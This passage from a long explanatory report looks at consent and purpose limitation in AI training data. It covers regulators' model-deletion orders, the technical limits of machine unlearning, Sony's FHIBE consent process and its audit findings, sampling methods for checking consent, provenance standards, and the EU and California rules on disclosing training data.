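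Regulators can still fine such a company for the training and the anonymisation. For any infringement, the opinion lists possible measures of increasing severity, from a temporary limit on processing to erasing part of the dataset, the whole dataset, or the model itself. Regulators must consider proportionality, including the risks to people, the amount of data, technical and financial feasibility, and whether retraining would solve the problem. The opinion refers to the same list in the anonymous scenario, so a regulator could argue for erasing an anonymous model. But the opinion also states that the model's operation should be unaffected, and no court has resolved this conflict.

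National law can be stricter. According to the opinion, Italy's data protection code bars anyone from using data that was processed in breach of the rules. But the Italian erasure orders against Clearview and the city of Trento concerned collections of data, and neither required anyone to destroy a trained language or speech model.

### Orders to destroy a model

In the United States, the FTC has gone further in practice. Its best-known case is against Everalbum, a California company that ran the photo storage app Ever. In 2017 Everalbum added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that the company later told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, when for most of them it was already on and they could not turn it off until April 2019.

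Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it sold to business customers. It kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

Under the settlement, which the FTC made final in May 2021, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete those photos and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent. It also had to delete every model and algorithm it had developed, wholly or partly, with users' photos or videos. The FTC had imposed a similar term on Cambridge Analytica in 2019, but Everalbum's was the first to attract attention as a remedy for AI training. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called it an "important course correction", because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built on improperly obtained data.

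How much the order hurt the company is hard to judge. Ever had closed in 2020, and the business, by then called Paravision, said its newest model used none of the users' data. Clarifai had also probably replaced its OkCupid-trained models long before it certified their deletion. Scatter Lab announced it would discard its model without waiting for an order. A deletion order hurts a company most when the model is new, but investigations usually take years.

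The FTC made Everalbum delete its models because of how the company had obtained the photos, whether or not anyone could recover a face from the models. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a similar European company could argue that its models were anonymous and that it therefore had nothing left to answer for in operating them. The FTC's remedy gives developers a stronger reason to ask where their data came from, but it can also require deleting a useful model because a small share of its data was wrongly collected.

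A later FTC order, issued in 2024, deals directly with bought data. X-Mode Social, succeeded by Outlogic, sold people's phone locations, which it got from its own apps, other companies' apps and other data sellers. The FTC alleged that X-Mode had not checked whether people using the outside apps had given informed consent, and that its own notices did not mention sales to government contractors for national security purposes. The company had to delete its past location data and any products or models made from it, unless it obtained consent or made the data non-sensitive. It also had to set up a programme to assess its suppliers and stop using data from those that could not show consent.

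The FTC's order against X-Mode, a data broker whose models were not chatbots, required a buyer to investigate consent at the source. No European decision about AI training has imposed that duty. Like Everalbum's, X-Mode's was a consent order, so no judge has tested whether the FTC could impose these terms on a company that contested them.

Such orders have since become less certain. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FTC finalised an order requiring the location broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel to delete historic data and products developed from it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then told the agency to review past orders and seek to change those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, though that case concerned fake reviews, not training data.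 The FTC's 2026 settlement over OkCupid's photos did not require any deletion. The FTC has not renounced model deletion, and older orders remain in force, but it does not currently look like a likely penalty in the United States.

Private plaintiffs can ask for the same remedy, as the Illinois residents suing Google over voice data have done, but they must first prove that the company used their recordings.

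### Removing one person from a trained model

Destroying a model is a blunt way to remove one customer's call. Under Article 17, people can ask a controller to erase data it processed unlawfully, and regulators can order erasure even if nobody asks. The journal note *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* (2025) observes that erasure can be technically complex for systems that learn from data.

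Erasing the customer's call from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Removing the call's effect from the model is difficult because each recording slightly changes a very large number of parameters during training, and later recordings change the same parameters again. No separate group of parameters holds what the model learned from her call.

The dependable method is to retrain the model without her data. This might take an afternoon for the supplier's small call-routing model. For a large language model it could take months and cost a lot of money, so no developer will do it for each request. Developers can instead collect requests and leave the data out of the next version. This protects people from future models, but the current one stays in use.

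Developers can avoid some of that cost by planning ahead. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove a person's data, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. The removal is exact, but each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. The method doesn't help a developer that has already trained a single large model on all the data.

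Other methods, called approximate unlearning, adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. Maini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TOFU* with 200 invented authors, whom no model could know about from elsewhere. They trained language models on 20 questions and answers about each author, tried to make the models forget some of the authors, and compared the results with models that had never seen those authors. None of the methods they tried matched those models well, and methods that removed more also tended to damage what the model knew about the remaining authors.

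Unlearning that appears to work can also be undone. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that methods designed to preserve general ability left about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in the models. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their parameters less precisely, as companies routinely do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters only slightly, and rounding reversed many of those changes. Newer methods may do better, but a developer that relies on one needs to test the version it releases.

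*CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* describes retraining and output filters as ways to respond to people's requests, if the developer can show that they work. It also says that tests and simulated attacks may reveal whether a model has learned about a particular person. A filter can stop a chatbot from printing a name or phone number, which may be all that someone wants, but it does not remove anything from the model, and anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

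A voice is harder to filter than a name. The developer can block a phone number by searching the output for its digits, but it would need a recording of the customer to recognise speech that sounds like hers. If the vendor had removed her name and account number from the dataset, the developer would also need a recording to find her calls, so she would have to give a new sample to the company she wanted to forget her voice.

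Developers also lose control of models they distribute. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. A company that has published its model's parameters can correct its own copy and ask others to do the same, but anyone who has already downloaded the old version can keep using it and build new models from it.

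## Can a developer check that contributors agreed?

A developer can rarely remove one person's data from a finished model, so it needs to find out before training whether that person agreed. The best documented attempt to do so is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of test photographs. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the work in detail, including the parts that went badly.

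FHIBE contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers may use it to test models and to build tools that reduce bias, but Sony's terms forbid any other training on it. The conditions for obtaining consent were about as good as a company can arrange, because Sony commissioned the photos and could dictate what its vendors told people. It also needed only thousands of pictures, whereas developers may train image models on billions.

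### How Sony collected the photos

Hutiri and Hoag (2025), two members of the team, describe how Sony chose its vendors in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. A datasheet is a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. They report that Sony compared ten candidates on price, speed and the range of people they could recruit, and searched online for complaints or lawsuits by people who had worked for them. Six vendors then ran a small trial, in which Sony assessed the quality of their photos and how they handled privacy. Sony chose four after a closer review of their security and their ability to follow privacy law. Xiang and colleagues report that the photos came from three vendors.

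The contracts let Sony see more of the recruitment process than most buyers of data can. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025) explains that vendors had to submit the text and images of their recruitment advertisements for approval. They also had to report how they would find people, how much they would pay and when they would disclose the rate. Vendors needed Sony's approval again to change their methods.

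Sony also required the invitation to explain that the project would build a large set of labelled images to help AI systems work more fairly for diverse people. It had to state that Sony would publish the photos with demographic details so that others could develop and evaluate AI with them. It also had to mention the pay range and the risk that strangers would misuse the pictures, for example for deepfakes or catfishing (posing as someone else online).

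The consent form named Sony and covered facial and biometric data, publication, and transfers to countries with weaker privacy law. Everyone in a photo had to sign one, including the 417 people who appeared next to the main subject, and everyone received a copy. Unlike Lovo's voice actors, Sony's participants learned who the client was and what it wanted. The invitation described a wider purpose than Sony's terms now allow, which is a much safer mistake than describing a narrower one.

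Xiang and colleagues also worried that participants might be pressured. They told vendors not to reward participants for recruiting others, and to give only general technical support during sign-up, in case a helper hurried someone past the consent form. Temporary workers collecting face scans for Google had described people being hurried in this way. All of Sony's documents were in English, so participants first had to answer two of three multiple-choice language questions correctly, and they could take the test twice. The test was a modest check on whether someone could understand a consent form covering biometric data and international transfers.

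Sony accepted only adults and excluded people living in mainland China, countries under US sanctions, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states, but all of them have laws on biometric or consumer data, including the Illinois law behind the 2026 voice lawsuits. Sony's lawyers apparently saw a risk in those states even with a signed form from every participant.

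### From 28,703 photos to 10,318

Sony did not rely on its vendors' own checks. It examined everything they delivered and threw most of it away.

| Reason for removal | Photos removed | Photos left |
|---|---|---|
| None (delivered by vendors) | | 28,703 |
| Poor quality or outside the specification | 6,868 | 21,835 |
| Problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 | 15,980 |
| Labelling errors, offensive content and other small faults | about 40 | about 15,940 |
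| Signs that the submitter might not be the person pictured | 3,848 | about 12,090 |
| Other exclusions, including random removal to balance demographic groups | about 1,770 | 10,318 |

The figure for forms is the most useful to a developer that buys data. Sony had vetted these vendors, tried them out and required them to attach signed forms to every picture, yet a fifth of the pictures they delivered had problems with their consent or copyright forms. Xiang and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of form or say how many were merely incomplete, so the figure does not show how many people had refused.

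The team first used Google's image search software to find photos that someone might have copied from the internet. If one photo of a person turned up online, they removed all the photos of that person, and in total they removed 321 photos of 70 people. For this task, 62% of the software's matches were false, often because two pictures showed the same landmark. The software also returned few results for photos containing people and could miss pages on social networks that require a login.

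Reviewers therefore looked for inconsistencies by hand, such as a landmark in the background that contradicted the location the participant had given. One specialist worked out where distinctive photos had been taken and then searched the web for copies, with a time limit for each. After the other removals, 2,017 people remained. The search was too slow to do for everyone, so the team checked a random sample of 400. They found 14 people's photos online (3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points) and removed those people too. At the same rate, searching for the other 1,617 people's photos would have found about 57 more people to remove.

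These numbers don't measure the rate of fraud. Sony discarded 64% of the photos it paid for, but many were blurred, badly framed or more than it needed from one demographic group. Even the suspicious photos include honest submissions. Participants could send in old pictures, so a woman who had once posted a holiday photo on a public page and then sold it to Sony would have been removed from the dataset. But a man who submitted pictures from his cousin's phone without permission would probably have passed, because no search engine had indexed them. The true rate of missing consent among the remaining participants could therefore be higher or lower than 3.5%.

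### What Sony could not establish

The main gap is that Sony could not confirm that the person who submitted a photo was the person in it. Participants signed electronically and remotely, so anyone who had someone else's pictures could sign in that person's place. The form could then be correctly worded, complete and dated even though the person in the photos had never heard of Sony. Checking passports would have helped, but Sony would have had to collect a much more sensitive document from every participant. Xiang and colleagues describe the difficulty as verifying identity while respecting privacy. They also took participants' stated ages on trust, although only adults could take part.

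Sony's researchers speculate that fair pay may have attracted fraud. The median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage. Vendors offered more for groups they found hard to recruit, such as older people. Minimum pay also depended on the participant's country, which gave people a reason to claim they lived in a richer one. Consistent with this explanation, the photos that Sony removed showed older people, lighter skin and European, American or Oceanian ancestry more often than the rest.

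A company that raises contributors' pay should also spend more on confirming who is being paid. This is not a reason to pay contributors less, since a company that copies photos from the web pays nothing and has no consent at all. Xiang and colleagues note that collecting photos in person, or specifying the clothes and setting, would have made that check easier. They accepted old photos taken anywhere because they wanted natural, varied pictures.

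A vendor could also ask each participant for a new photo in a pose chosen at random, which someone with a folder of copied pictures would struggle to supply. Similarly, Google makes people read a statement of consent aloud before it copies their voice, so the agreement is in the voice that the model will imitate. Both methods become less reliable as software gets better at generating faces and voices.

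Other datasets give a developer far less to check. The team compared FHIBE with 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test models for fairness, and found only four whose creators mention obtaining consent. The creators of two of these, Casual Conversations v2 and the Chicago Face Database, don't explain how they obtained it. Dollar Street's creators do, but AI development was not among the purposes they stated. Most of the 27 came from the web, directly or through another dataset, and the creators of seven have since withdrawn them. Contributors may have consented even if a paper doesn't mention it, but the paper then gives a buyer no information to help confirm it.

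Participants in Sony's dataset can withdraw their consent. Sony stores names and consent forms separately from the photos but keeps the link between them. Hutiri and Hoag write that Sony will act on a withdrawal within 30days, publish a new version of the dataset and ask everyone who downloaded the old one by email to delete it. Sony does not monitor what those users do with the photos, so it has to trust them to comply. It also told participants in advance that withdrawing would not affect models or publications others had already produced from their data.

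### What would this cost for training data?

Collection cost about $308,500, or $10.75 for each photo delivered and $29.90 for each photo released. Adding about $450,000 in fixed costs for quality checks, legal work and the data platform brings the cost per released photo to $73.51. This leaves out the pay of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who spent at least part of their time on the project over two to three years. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says that the team had expected the work to be no "big deal", and that their request was much more complicated than anything the vendors had handled before.

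CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, which its creators gathered from the web for research on training image models. Replacing all of it at Sony's price of $29.90 per photo would cost about $380 billion, which nobody will pay. But many of the images show no people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 100 million contain faces that CommonPool's automatic blurring missed. That many photos would cost about $3 billion at the same price. A million photos for a more specialised model would cost $30 million, which the largest developers could afford but a university could not.

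Those sums probably overstate the price of consent. Sony also paid for detailed labels and for people of varied ages and ancestries from around the world, and the fixed costs would be tiny per photo in a dataset of millions. Photos themselves can be cheap to collect. GeoDE, a set of 61,940 photos without people in them, cost $1.08 per image, excluding the researchers' time.

Developers also need consent from each person, however many files that person contributes. Sony's collection cost was about $156 per person in FHIBE, and each person appears in only a handful of photos. A speaker can sign one form for 20 hours of recordings, so consent adds much less to the price of an hour of speech than Sony's figures suggest.

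Some researchers already collect training data this way. In *SteerDuplex* (2026), a paper about models that hold spoken conversations, contributors earned $25 to $40 an hour and knew beforehand that their recordings would be used for training and evaluation. Reviewers rejected any recording that lacked a speaker's permission, and the instructions banned bystanders' voices. This approach is realistic for a speech product, but it does not scale to a general model that learns from most of the public web. Xiang told AIhub that she hopes developers will find ways to train on smaller datasets while others make ethical collection cheaper, so that the two might "meet in the middle".

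### What have audits of existing datasets found?

Most developers start with data that somebody else collected. The largest audit of such data covers copyright licences, not consent. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) examined 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models, that is, to adjust a trained model's behaviour with further examples.

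The researchers worked with lawyers to trace the licence of each dataset, then compared their findings with the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers look for data. Those sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The researchers reduced that share to about 30% by reading papers and original web pages, which shows that much of the missing information existed but was not listed on the sites.

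Where a site did list a licence, the licence was often wrong. The researchers report error rates above 50%, but by their counts this applies only to Hugging Face, where 54% of the listed licences fell into a different category of permitted use from the one they had established. The figure was about a third on GitHub and one in seven on Papers with Code. Errors often made a dataset look freer to use than it was. Many arose because someone had applied the licence for a project's software to its data.

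Even a correct licence covers copyright, not contributors' consent, which matters for the roughly 16% of datasets that drew on social media. The audit's findings on licences still suggest that records of consent are unlikely to have survived better, because licences have standard names and a place to be entered on hosting sites, while consent usually has neither.

In a later audit, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, 12.8 million images and captions, in April 2025. Software flagged possible personal information, and the researchers checked the flagged items by hand because the software was often wrong. They found credit cards, passports, birth certificates and details of children's health. From the sample, they estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 résumés of people who can also be found online. The estimate is a minimum because the software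 misses a lot and the text search covered mainly English.

The researchers also found 142 items that linked a full name to a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. One, whose details they disguised, showed a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the photo to a news site for an article, but it later became training material. An audit like this can prove that personal data is present and sometimes show why the person first shared it, but it cannot measure how many people agreed to training, because nobody had asked them.

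CommonPool also shows how developers can miss refusals. Its creators distribute links, and each developer downloads the images from the original websites. By April 2025 about 21% of the links no longer worked, and in roughly a fifth of those cases the website had denied access. A developer that downloaded the collection two years earlier may still have the images behind those links. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines CommonPool for signs that the owners of images or websites object to scraping and AI training. Those signs are worth respecting, but they come from photographers and site operators, who are often not the people in the pictures.

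*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) examines whether the creators of each dataset describe an ethics review, how they recruited speakers and whether the licence allows AI training. An outsider can check these points without the collector's help, so they are a sensible first screen. But the answers depend on what the creators chose to write down, and the speakers don't contribute to them.

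### Which checks prove the most?

A developer has four main ways to check whether contributors agreed. The table lists them from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Check | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the contract | The seller promised that it had the right to sell the data | Any promise that is false or careless |
| Inspecting consent forms and notices | What contributors read, when, and whether each item has a record | Forged signatures, and anything a recruiter said that contradicted the form |
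| Testing a random sample against outside evidence, such as image searches | Roughly how common a detectable problem is in the whole dataset | Problems that the test cannot recognise |
| Recontacting contributors | Whether a person exists, remembers agreeing, and understood the purpose | People who do not reply, faulty memories, and impostors who gave their own contact details |

Recontacting contributors is the strongest check because it is the only one that reaches them, and it also gives them a chance to refuse. An impostor who entered his own email address will confirm that he agreed, so the developer or an auditor should compare the person with the data, for example on a short video call or by asking for a new voice sample. People who agreed may also be more willing to reply than people who feel cheated, so if 100 of 300 people reply and all confirm, the developer has learned little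 about the other 200. The vendor should normally make the first contact, because contributors may never have heard of the developer.

The best first check is sometimes a weaker one, such as reading what contributors were originally told. This takes little effort and exposes most cases where data collected for one purpose is being used for another. OkCupid's privacy policy or Lovo's messages to its voice actors would have been enough to warn a buyer.

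For the electricity supplier's archive, the developer would not have to look at many records. Every caller in a given period heard the same recorded message, so a few dated versions of it would show what all the callers had been told about the purpose.

Paperwork is much weaker evidence when the false statement was spoken, as the workers who collected face scans for Google say it was. An auditor could have learned this only from the people scanned or the workers who approached them. A developer should therefore focus on interviews when recruiters collected the data face to face, and begin with the archived notices when the data came from an app or website.

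### How many records does a sample need?

A developer cannot recontact a million contributors, so it has to check a sample. Suppose that 1% of the records in a dataset lack valid consent and the developer picks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 have valid consent is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one record that lacks valid consent.

That result is reassuring for a fairly small effort, but it assumes that the developer recognises every bad record it checks. If the check misses some, the chance of finding even one falls quickly.

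| Share of bad records that the check recognises | Chance that 300 checks reveal at least one |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| One in five | 45% |
| One in ten | 26% |
| None | 0% |

A developer whose check detects only one in ten bad records would have to examine about 3,000 records to get back to 95% confidence. If the check detects none, as when a reviewer reads forms that an impostor has filled in correctly, a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in a wrong conclusion. Sony's team could look for photos that were already online, but they had no test that would catch the man who submitted his cousin's pictures.

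If 300 perfect checks find nothing wrong, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are bad. In a dataset of a million people, up to almost 10,000 might still never have agreed. If the checks find one bad record, the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 2%, and it makes sense to draw a larger sample and trace the bad record to its source.

The developer also has to draw the sample itself, at random, from a complete list. A vendor's demonstration set is not a random sample, and neither are the first 300 records delivered, which may all come from the vendor's best supplier. Sampling people usually makes more sense than sampling files. Sony let each participant submit up to ten photos, so an impostor probably sent several, and the team sampled 400 people for its manual search.

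### What blocks an audit in practice

Sony could inspect forms and approve advertisements because it had written those rights into its contracts before anyone took part. A developer that buys a dataset after it has been collected has to ask for whatever records the vendor kept.

The vendor has commercial reasons not to name its suppliers and contributors. The list is a large part of what it has to sell, and a buyer that knew the names could go straight to them next time. If the vendor sells the same recordings to several developers, it may also refuse to let one of them contact the speakers. Developers are hardly more open about their own sources. Mahari and colleagues observe that fewer developers document where their data came from, and that they have less reason to acknowledge it now that copyright holders are looking more closely.

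Contributors' privacy is a better reason for refusing. A signed consent form contains a name, a signature and often an email address, so it can identify someone more easily than the recording it belongs to. If the vendor gives the forms to every potential buyer to show that it handles personal data properly, it discloses more personal data.

Good collectors make it even harder to check consent by separating contributors' identities from their data. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a dataset of speech in Kenyan languages, used phone numbers and identity details only to pay people and labelled the recordings with numbers rather than names. This protects speakers well, but a developer that wanted to ask a speaker about her consent would have to rely on the project to find her, and the project might no longer be able to.

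A vendor can allow some checks without revealing contributors' identities to the developer. It can show the forms with the names covered, which lets the developer check the wording and dates but not who signed. It can also let an auditor read the originals on the vendor's premises and report only the results, and a certification body could do the same for many buyers. The vendor can also send the developer's questions to contributors chosen by the auditor, so that the developer never sees their addresses.

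Subcontracting puts more distance between the developer and the person who recruits contributors. Sony allowed its vendors to subcontract if they asked first. In other projects, a vendor may hire an agency, which hires local recruiters, who approach people in the street. The developer can receive signed forms through this chain, but it can't hear what the recruiters said. Its contract is with the company at the top, which may not know the recruiters' names. A developer can require the vendor to list every subcontractor and label each record with the one that supplied it. If the audit finds a problem, the developer can discard one recruiter's records and keep the others.

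Agreement is hardest to check in merged datasets, even when the people who merge them are conscientious. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) combined 61 existing speech collections, with 21,595 speakers in 17 languages. The merged collection is intended to improve speech recognition for people with dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. They recorded each collection's licence and origin, removed duplicates, and left out an unofficial copy of a student project. They hold individual participants' consent records from only a few of the 61 sources. For the others they depend on what earlier collectors did, and many of those collectors' terms prevent them from passing the audio on.

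The terms of use also differ between sources. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) reports that data-use agreements for recordings of brain activity range from bans on specific uses, such as identifying participants, to phrases as open as "agree for future research on health and disease". A developer that pools such sources has to follow the narrowest terms for everything or keep track of which terms apply to which recording. Often it can do neither, because people lose track of the original sources after data has been repackaged a few times, as Mahari and colleagues found with text.

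Sampling also works less well on merged data. A developer that drew 300 speakers at random from a collection like CANDOR would learn something about the whole, but would have only about five speakers from the average source, too few to tell a good source from a bad one. To test every source as strictly as the whole, it would need up to 300 speakers from each of the 61 sources. Many sources have fewer than 300 speakers, and the developer would have to ask everyone in them.

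## Can consent be certified or documented for a buyer?

A developer that buys a merged dataset cannot interview everyone in it, so it wants evidence of consent to come with the files. Companies, standards bodies and legislators have created certificates, dataset labels, signed files, consent records and public disclosures that might supply some of this evidence. Their value to a buyer concerned about purpose limitation depends on what they record, who checks the entries, and whether they include what contributors were told.

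### Certificates

Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission to use their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all the data to be supplied for training under a contract with a party that has the necessary rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or fully owned by the developer. The developer must also investigate its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used to train each model.

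The applicant describes all this in writing. Fairly Trained's staff review the submission, may ask for more information, and repeat the evaluation every year. The submission fee is $150 to $500, depending on the company's revenue, which is too little to pay for contacting many contributors.

Fairly Trained's certificate mainly concerns copyright. It is meant to distinguish developers that license their data from those that copy it and say that US law allows this. A licence from a record label or picture library counts as consent, though Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about whether this is enough. An electricity supplier that trained a voice model on its own customers' calls could probably qualify without asking the callers for consent.

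Under Article 42 of the GDPR, a company can ask an accredited certification body, or in some countries the regulator, to certify that a particular way of using personal data complies with the regulation. Auditors apply criteria approved by a national regulator or the European Data Protection Board, and a certificate lasts at most three years. In October 2022 the Board approved Europrivacy, the first set of criteria for use throughout the EU.

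An Article 42 auditor has to consider purpose limitation, because companies must comply with it. But the certificate covers one company's handling of data and does not transfer to whoever buys a dataset. If the supplier had a certificate for its quality reviews and then sold the recordings, that certificate would give the buyer no information about the sale. A vendor could apply for a certificate for the resale, and the auditors would then need to see the message callers had heard. That certificate would be much more useful to a developer, although it would not relieve either company of its legal responsibility.

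### Labels on datasets and files

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium whose members include IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, designed its Data Provenance Standards for companies that acquire data from others. Nineteen companies drew up the eight original standards, which the Alliance announced in November 2023. According to Garrepy's *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards*, the Alliance reduced them to three in 2024, after more than 50 organisations helped test them.

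The supplier describes its dataset in a fixed, machine-readable format. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* says this description includes where the data came from, what has happened to it since, who may use it, its intended use and any restrictions. CDP Institute's *Why data provenance standards are essential for modern marketing success* (2024) explains that suppliers must also describe the consent they obtained when they collected personal data. Garrepy reports that the 2024 version of the format puts more emphasis on the wording shown to users when their data is collected.

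That wording is close to what a buyer needs. A developer that read "we record calls to check the quality of our service" in the label would know that training speech recognition was a new purpose. The intended-use entry is less reliable, because it describes what the supplier thinks the data is good for. A vendor could truthfully write "training speech recognition" there about calls that were recorded for quality checks.

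IBM tested the standards on its own process for approving datasets. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* reports that review times fell by 58% for data from other companies and by 62% for IBM's own. IBM says in *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) that other improvements made at the same time contributed to the faster reviews. It adds that public information about datasets can be wrong or missing, so staff have to find the details themselves. IBM's experts checked the completed descriptions with the employees who had written them. This is a good way to find confusing questions on a form, but it cannot establish whether a supplier has told the truth about consent.

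OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards, is turning the Alliance's work into a formal specification. Its committee first met in April 2025 and hoped to finish by the end of that year. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) announced a first draft, dated 7 May 2026, and asked for comments by 12 June. The committee plans labels for whole databases, tables and columns. One label can accurately describe thousands of calls if every caller heard the same message, but it would be much less accurate for recordings whose speakers each received different assurances in a private chat.

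According to PYMNTS's *American Express, Mastercard and Others Behind New Standards for Enterprise AI*, the Alliance also acknowledged a larger gap at launch, describing the standards as "less applicable" to large language models trained on public data from across the web.

Researchers have also developed forms for documenting datasets, such as the datasheet, which Sony completed for FHIBE, its set of test photographs. Datasheets include a question about the exact wording people agreed to, but the dataset's creators answer it themselves and can leave it blank. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, makes dataset descriptions readable by software. Its basic fields include the creator, licence and file structure. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that creators fill in such forms unevenly.

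Content credentials are attached to individual files, not to a dataset. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes the specification. A camera or editing program adds a cryptographically signed statement of where an image, video or recording came from and how it was edited. Anyone can check the signature to see whether the file has changed since. A companion specification lets the signer state whether others may use the file to train AI.

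Signed credentials offer the strongest verification of these tools, but they cover the file's history, not consent. A photographer can sign a portrait without the sitter's agreement, and the signature is still valid. A missing credential proves nothing either, because most files never had one.

### Consent records

ISO/IEC TS 27560, a technical specification published in 2023, is the instrument closest to consent provenance. It sets out what an organisation should record about a person's consent: who the person and the controller are, which notice applied, what the purposes were, when the person agreed and whether they have since withdrawn. The organisation can give the person a copy, called a receipt.

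The Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group develops shared terms for describing uses of personal data. Its *DPV Schemas for implementing Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC 27560:2023* explains how to put consent records into a form that software can process and how to send them from one organisation to another. A vendor could attach a coded record to each recording without disclosing the speakers' names. The developer's software could then reject any recording whose permitted purposes did not include training, and the vendor could send an update if a speaker withdrew consent.

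The organisation that collected the data writes the consent records and no outside body checks them, so a vague purpose stays vague. If Scatter Lab, the Korean chatbot company, had kept such records, each would have shown that a user agreed to "new service development" by logging in. Contributors can still check their consent receipt against what later happened to their data.

The specification also covers only consent. An electricity supplier that records calls on the basis of legitimate interests never asked its customers to agree, so it has no consent to document. Its archive could reach a vendor with no consent records, and the supplier would not have broken the law by failing to make them. Here, a dated copy of the notice would be more useful to the buyer than a consent record.

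### What the law requires developers to disclose

Only one of the new disclosure laws mentions the purpose for which people originally gave their data. Article 10(2)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take account of their data's origin when managing it and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection". High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan.

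Developers do not have to comply yet. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to the National Law Review, these products include machinery and medical devices.

Even then, developers will not have to publish the original purpose. They will keep it in technical documentation that regulators can inspect, while businesses that use a system will receive information about its training data only where relevant. The GDPR already deals with training on data collected for another purpose, so Article 10 doesn't forbid it. In practice, Article 10 means that someone has to ask the vendor what the original purpose was. A developer that had documented its data as "complaint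 calls, recorded for quality control" could hardly tell a regulator later that it didn't know.

Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A provider states in the template whether it licensed data from rights holders or obtained private datasets from others, and what kinds of material the data includes. The template does not require providers to state what the people in those datasets were told.

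OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers that model and all later releases in its life cycle. Customers can look up a model by name, so these summaries are easier to use than one general statement about everything a company has trained. But with categories as broad as "audio", a person whose recorded call was sold by a vendor could not tell whether it was included.

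California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data online if Californians can use the system, according to Public.Law's copy of *Civil Code section 3111*. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and lists twelve kinds of information, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when they were collected.

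The law uses the word "purpose" to mean the developer's purpose for the AI product. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, developers must describe how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of the product. A company can do this fully without finding out why people gave up their data.

#### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted their California documentation by 1 January 2026, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, information from users and human trainers, synthetic data, and "data that we partner with third parties to access". The last phrase could describe a newspaper archive, a collection of support calls or a library of medical images. It does not name the companies that supplied the data, so a reader cannot look up the notices those companies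 gave.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured than OpenAI's short summary, and expects many smaller developers to base their own on these two. That is discouraging for contributors, because PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both companies' disclosures as broad and well short of detailing individual datasets.

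In its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), the language model developer Inflection AI says it uses public, licensed and proprietary datasets, some of which it commissioned. It gives the data's purpose as furthering its mission to create "human-centered AI models". This may satisfy the law, but it would not tell someone who recorded a conversation for one of Inflection's contractors whether the contractor had described the project honestly.

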